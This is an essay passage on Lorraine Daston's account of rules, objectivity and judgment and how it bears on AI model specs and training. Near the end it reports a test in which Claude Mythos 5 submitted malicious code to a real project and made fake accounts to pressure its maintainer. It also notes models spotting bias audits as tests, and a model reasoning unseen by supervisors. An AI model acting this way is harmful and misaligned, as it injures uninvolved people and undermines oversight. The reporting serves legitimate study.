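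The word "doomed" was too sweeping. Proving a famous conjecture takes as much improvisation as almost any job, and Aaronson writes that everyone in his field who cared about clearly stated problems is now in the same position as Moshkovitz. In Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rush to publish a milestone because of rumours of a coming AI proof. The résumé study also supports this for a more ordinary task, since both of its models chose better than the recruiters, at least by the firm's own standard.

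Her argument is stronger for work in which conditions change and mistakes are hard to detect than it is for mathematics. Mathematicians can tolerate an unreliable model because a proof checker can catch a bad proof before anyone relies on it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on roughly nine out of ten, but those failures wasted little beyond computing time. By contrast, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of a high risk score never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble.

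### Her two remedies

Daston's first remedy is to use AI for the predictable parts of the world, such as astronomical calculation, and leave the rest to people. By 2026 her example greatly understated what AI could do, because an astronomer's computer applies a known formula, while AI had produced new proofs without one. But both kinds of work have fixed rules, so the proofs go beyond her example without contradicting her advice.

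It is harder to know beforehand which parts of the world will stay predictable. Daston suspects that software engineers are poorly placed to judge. She described the all-inclusive environment Google provides for its employees as one of her islands of stability, and as having little in common with most people's lives. She also suspects that women's lives contain more surprises than men's, because the jobs women now hold were designed for people with a different kind of support at home. She offered no data for either suspicion. The Chicago study shows that the difficulty is not limited to sheltered engineers, because in the early 1990s hardly anyone expected crime to fall as far as it did.

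Her second remedy is to move decisions about software standards from companies to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Geneva body that sets world standards for thousands of products. Its technical committees are supposed to accept only technical arguments. Daston had read an ethnography of one committee, in which experienced members used the coffee break to privately reprimand anyone who pushed a national or company interest. She hoped that common standards would prevent a monopoly and stop companies from releasing programs with bugs and leaving customers to find them. She called the idea "perhaps utopian" and said it would not solve the whole problem.

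ISO was already working on AI when she spoke, and in December 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage their AI systems. A standard for the systems themselves would need reliable tests, which are hard to design. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models gave tied rankings to candidates who were identical apart from their names, and in 89 per cent of cases they identified the request, unprompted, as a likely test of bias. The researchers got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality. They also warn that passing a test in one format does not show that a model would pass in another. A committee that took up Daston's proposal would have to disguise its tests, run them in several formats, and repeat them as the world changed.

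## What does she say happens to human judgment, and can a machine supply it?

Daston advises using AI only in the predictable parts of the world, which leaves the rest to human judgment. She thinks people have distrusted human judgment for about two hundred years, and she traces the distrust to the rise of objectivity as a scientific ideal.

### Guarding against oneself

On The Good Robot, Daston described objectivity as one of several "epistemic virtues", which help people find the truth much as moral virtues help them to be good. Each epistemic virtue guards against a particular failing, and these virtues can conflict, just as honesty and kindness do when a beloved colleague asks for a candid opinion of his boring book. Eighteenth-century researchers mainly feared getting lost in nature's complexity. Early in the nineteenth century, scientists began to worry that they might select data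 that fit a favourite theory without noticing.

Daston's example is the path of a comet. Choppy air, an unsteady telescope or the observer's head cold can shift a measurement, so the recorded positions scatter. Astronomers knew from Newton that the path had to be a certain kind of curve, and for a long time they chose the one that looked best. In the 1820s and 1830s, she says, they became anxious about this and began to replace their judgment with formulas.

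The best-known formula was the method of least squares, which Legendre, one of Prony's mathematicians, had published in 1805 in a work on comets. It picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measurements. For repeated measurements of a single quantity, this gives the ordinary average. If five nights give readings of 10, 11, 11, 12 and 16, an astronomer who remembers that the last night was hazy might ignore the 16 and settle on 11. The formula gives 12, whoever applies it. This keeps a pet theory from influencing the result, but it also excludes what the astronomer remembers about the haze. In 1852 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published a formula for deciding which readings to throw out, so even that choice no longer had to depend on the observer.

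Daston calls objectivity a negative virtue because it works by blocking particular influences. An algorithm looks objective because it can do this too: a program that never receives an applicant's name can't respond to it. Other biases can still get in, as they did with hiring and sentencing software. Daston said there is "nothing intrinsically neutral or objective about an algorithm per se".

Daston favours mechanical safeguards where people badly want a certain answer. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so hope affects treated and untreated patients alike. She would also take every statistical precaution in studies of racial or gender differences, but she would first ask why anyone wanted the study, just as everyone would be puzzled by a large project comparing blue-eyed and brown-eyed people.

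Daston called judgment "both necessary and precarious", and she complains that dividing the world into the objective and the subjective left no place for it. Liking vanilla ice cream is subjective, and the output of a formula is supposed to be objective. Judgment fits neither category, because people can give good or bad reasons for a judgment, which they can't do for a taste in ice cream, but no formula can produce it.

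### Telling cases apart

Daston follows Immanuel Kant in defining judgment as the ability to apply universals to particulars. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that discretion is the part of judgment that tells similar-looking cases apart, decides which rule fits, and adjusts the rule if necessary. Kant allowed little room for discretion in morals. He notoriously held that a person may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door asking for a friend hidden in the house.

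The alternative is casuistry, or case-by-case moral reasoning, which has had a bad name since the seventeenth century. Daston thinks people still use it all the time, for instance in "The Ethicist", an advice column in the New York Times. A mother might ask whether to tell her daughter that they are not biologically related. There are good reasons on both sides, and the answer depends on the particular child and family. Casuists use rules, but they have to weigh several competing ones.

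Daston's legal example is precedent in English and American courts. Lawyers arguing a manslaughter case can draw on many earlier ones, but only some are relevant. Experienced lawyers and judges tend to know which cases are relevant and which of their features matter. Daston says that no mechanical rule, meaning one that somebody could program into a computer, can make that decision. This is plausible, because a rule for finding similar cases would first have to specify which similarities count, which is what the lawyers are arguing about.

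A computer might still be able to do it, because a language model, like a law student, can learn from examples without such a rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the defendant's character did not, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. Prompting the model to act more like a human judge had little success. GPT-4o is an old model now, and the researchers supplied the precedent, so they did not test the step that Daston considers hardest. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that experienced judges use their discretion on legally relevant factors.

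### Why people suspect discretion

On the unSILOed Podcast, Daston gave two reasons for the suspicion. In politics, people assume that discretion leads to favouritism or corruption. In the theory of knowledge, nobody can explain how people think with models and examples, although they do it constantly.

The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn ran into the second problem. He argued in 1962 that scientists learn their trade mostly from model solutions, and solve new problems by seeing them as similar to old ones. He admitted that scientists could not restate this knowledge as rules. Nicholas Heron recounts in the Sydney Review of Books that critics accused Kuhn of glorifying subjectivity or even irrationality. Heron reads Daston's book as a reply to both sides, since Kuhn and his critics all assumed that models and rules are opposites.

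Daston says that people can give reasons for a judgment and also that they can't explain how they reach it. These remarks are compatible, because a judge can defend a choice of precedent without knowing how it came to mind. But the reasons a judge gives afterwards may not be the ones that decided the matter, so suspicion of judgment isn't just a prejudice in favour of formulas.

### The case for rules

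Daston concedes that human judgment can be inconsistent, which she told Gross is "prima facie evidence for injustice", because a decision that seems just in one case may be unjust as a general practice. Early probability theory was partly an attempt to make judgment more consistent. Sixteenth-century jurists had already assigned fractions to different kinds of evidence. A sighting of the suspect leaving a murder scene with a bloody sword counted for a great deal, while a maid's report that her master seemed agitated hours later counted for very little.

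The mathematicians still treated the judgment of reasonable people as the standard. One case in Daston's first book is the St. Petersburg problem, a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. To find the average winnings, one multiplies each prize by its probability and adds up the results:

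½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum has no limit, so according to the theory a player should pay any price to play. No sensible person would pay more than a few ducats, and the mathematicians took this as a fault in the theory. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed fixing it by counting how useful the money is to the player, since an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

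Kahneman and Tversky drew the opposite conclusion from a similar conflict. In 1983 they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky blamed human reasoning. Their long-time critic Gerd Gigerenzer, who is Daston's husband, puts more of the blame on the question. Far fewer people make the mistake when researchers ask how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description.

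Daston points out that the older standard was also flawed, because the "reasonable" people were a small elite of men. The Marquis de Condorcet wanted schools to teach probability so that other citizens could reason as well as the elite did. He didn't want them to learn the multiplication tables by rote, because that would be merely mechanical.

The fullest recent argument for rules is *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. At one insurance company, they found that two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55 per cent, while executives had expected about 10 per cent. They also cite a study in which 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same imaginary defendants. In one case, the average proposed prison term was about a year and the longest was 15 years.

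Their central equation separates noise from bias, the average error that a group of judges shares:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

If a group of assessors is 3 points too high on average, and their judgments scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points, their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A rule with the same bias but no scatter reduces the error to 9, even though it does nothing to correct the bias.

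The book's most difficult finding for Daston comes from studies in which researchers fitted a simple formula to an expert's past judgments. The formula often predicted outcomes better than the expert did. Much of what the experts presumably saw as careful adjustment to the individual case must therefore have been noise.

Kahneman and his co-authors allow for exceptions. They borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, which anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore. Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions where there are none. Thick rules largely serve to prepare people for exceptions, so the disagreement is mostly about how common these are and how well people recognize them. *Noise* is much more convincing about an underwriter, who prices many similar risks and can compare the results, than about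 the mother writing to "The Ethicist", who has one daughter and will never find out what the other choice would have done. When the world changes, as it did for the Chicago risk tools, a rule produces the same error for everybody until somebody corrects it.

### Does unused judgment weaken?

Daston told the unSILOed Podcast that judgment, like any other faculty, wastes away without exercise, and that people are in danger of becoming "judgmentally flabby". Heron similarly ends his review by doubting that people can still be counted on to have the skills to adapt thick rules when a crisis brings them back.

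Peter Galison, Daston's co-author on *Objectivity*, fears something slightly different. He argues that repeated contact with AI is changing what people understand by judgment, and stripping it of ethics and feeling. The abstract of his Einstein Forum lecture, *AI Has No Judgment* (Galison, 2025), lists bail decisions, estimates of collateral damage in war, and the reading of MRI scans as examples. If he is right, practice alone won't help, because people could keep making decisions every day with a poorer idea of what a decision involves.

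The best-known evidence on skills is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

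This is the pattern Daston would predict, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also became busier, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Total examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was off, which would be easier to reverse.

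Spotting a growth also depends more on trained, alert looking than on discretion. The same test would be harder to run on judges or social workers, because their decisions can't be checked against anything like the laboratory report that confirms whether a growth was there. Daston's fear is reasonable but nearly untested for the kind of judgment she cares about most.

### Can a machine follow a thick rule?

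Daston does not seem to have applied her idea of thick rules to language models, so the comparison here goes beyond what she has said. Her recent interviews offer little help. Luca Sciortino interviewed her in Rome in November 2024, and the interview was published in *The British Journal for the History of Science* in 2025, according to Progressive Geographies' *For a history of human rationality*. In his introduction to Cambridge University Press' *A conversation with the historian of science Lorraine Daston*, Sciortino says the last part will shed light on present-day problems, but he doesn't name AI among them. The notes to her 2025 podcast with Schatten include one relevant piece of advice, apparently hers, that it is better to have "very few rules" and to formulate them as general principles.

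OpenAI has moved in roughly that direction with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover, which is much the same reason Daston gives for thick rules.

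A thick rule also needs good examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. The old chess books did better, since they told players when to give up the more valuable piece. Mowshowitz also considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the change may be smaller than the new headings suggest.

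The journalist Vauhini Vara had already connected the Model Spec with Daston's work, through objectivity rather than rules. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025) reports that Vara's article in *The Atlantic* quotes Daston and Galison's book, in a passage about an "improvised contraption" made of mismatched parts. The quotation is apt because OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to assume an objective point of view, and by Daston's account objectivity is a collection of precautions against different failings. Telling a model not to take sides may keep its own opinions out of an answer, but someone still has to decide which sides deserve a mention.

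Writing a thick rule is easier than getting a model to follow it. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a written "constitution", has published some evidence on what works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which they had to act themselves. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

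That looks like the difference between learning a thick rule and memorizing a list of thin ones. But the result comes from particular models and tests. Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

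One incident shows how a model can state a rule and still fail to apply it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, though when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model had the right general principle but failed to recognize that it applied to this case. Kant assigned that step to judgment, and Daston assigns it to discretion. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

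Daston's point that nobody can explain how people use models and examples applies to these systems too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so supervisors can learn less by reading what it writes. But researchers can examine a model's internal activity while it works, and they can rerun a case with one fact changed, as the institute did. Nobody can do either with a judge, so machine discretion is easier to test than human discretion, though it may be less reliable than a good lawyer's.

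Daston also argues, in a passage that Schatten's notes quote, that at some point "executive discretion" has to stop the endless series of rules about rules. In a Benedictine monastery, the abbot exercises that discretion. The Rule allows each monk one cup of wine a day, as Heron recounts, but lets the abbot grant more if the work or the summer heat requires it. OpenAI wants its models to use judgment while remaining subject to human oversight, which makes them more like the monks than the abbot. This arrangement depends on supervisors who can recognize when a model has made a bad exception, and they will have to keep that skill while the models handle most of the ordinary cases.
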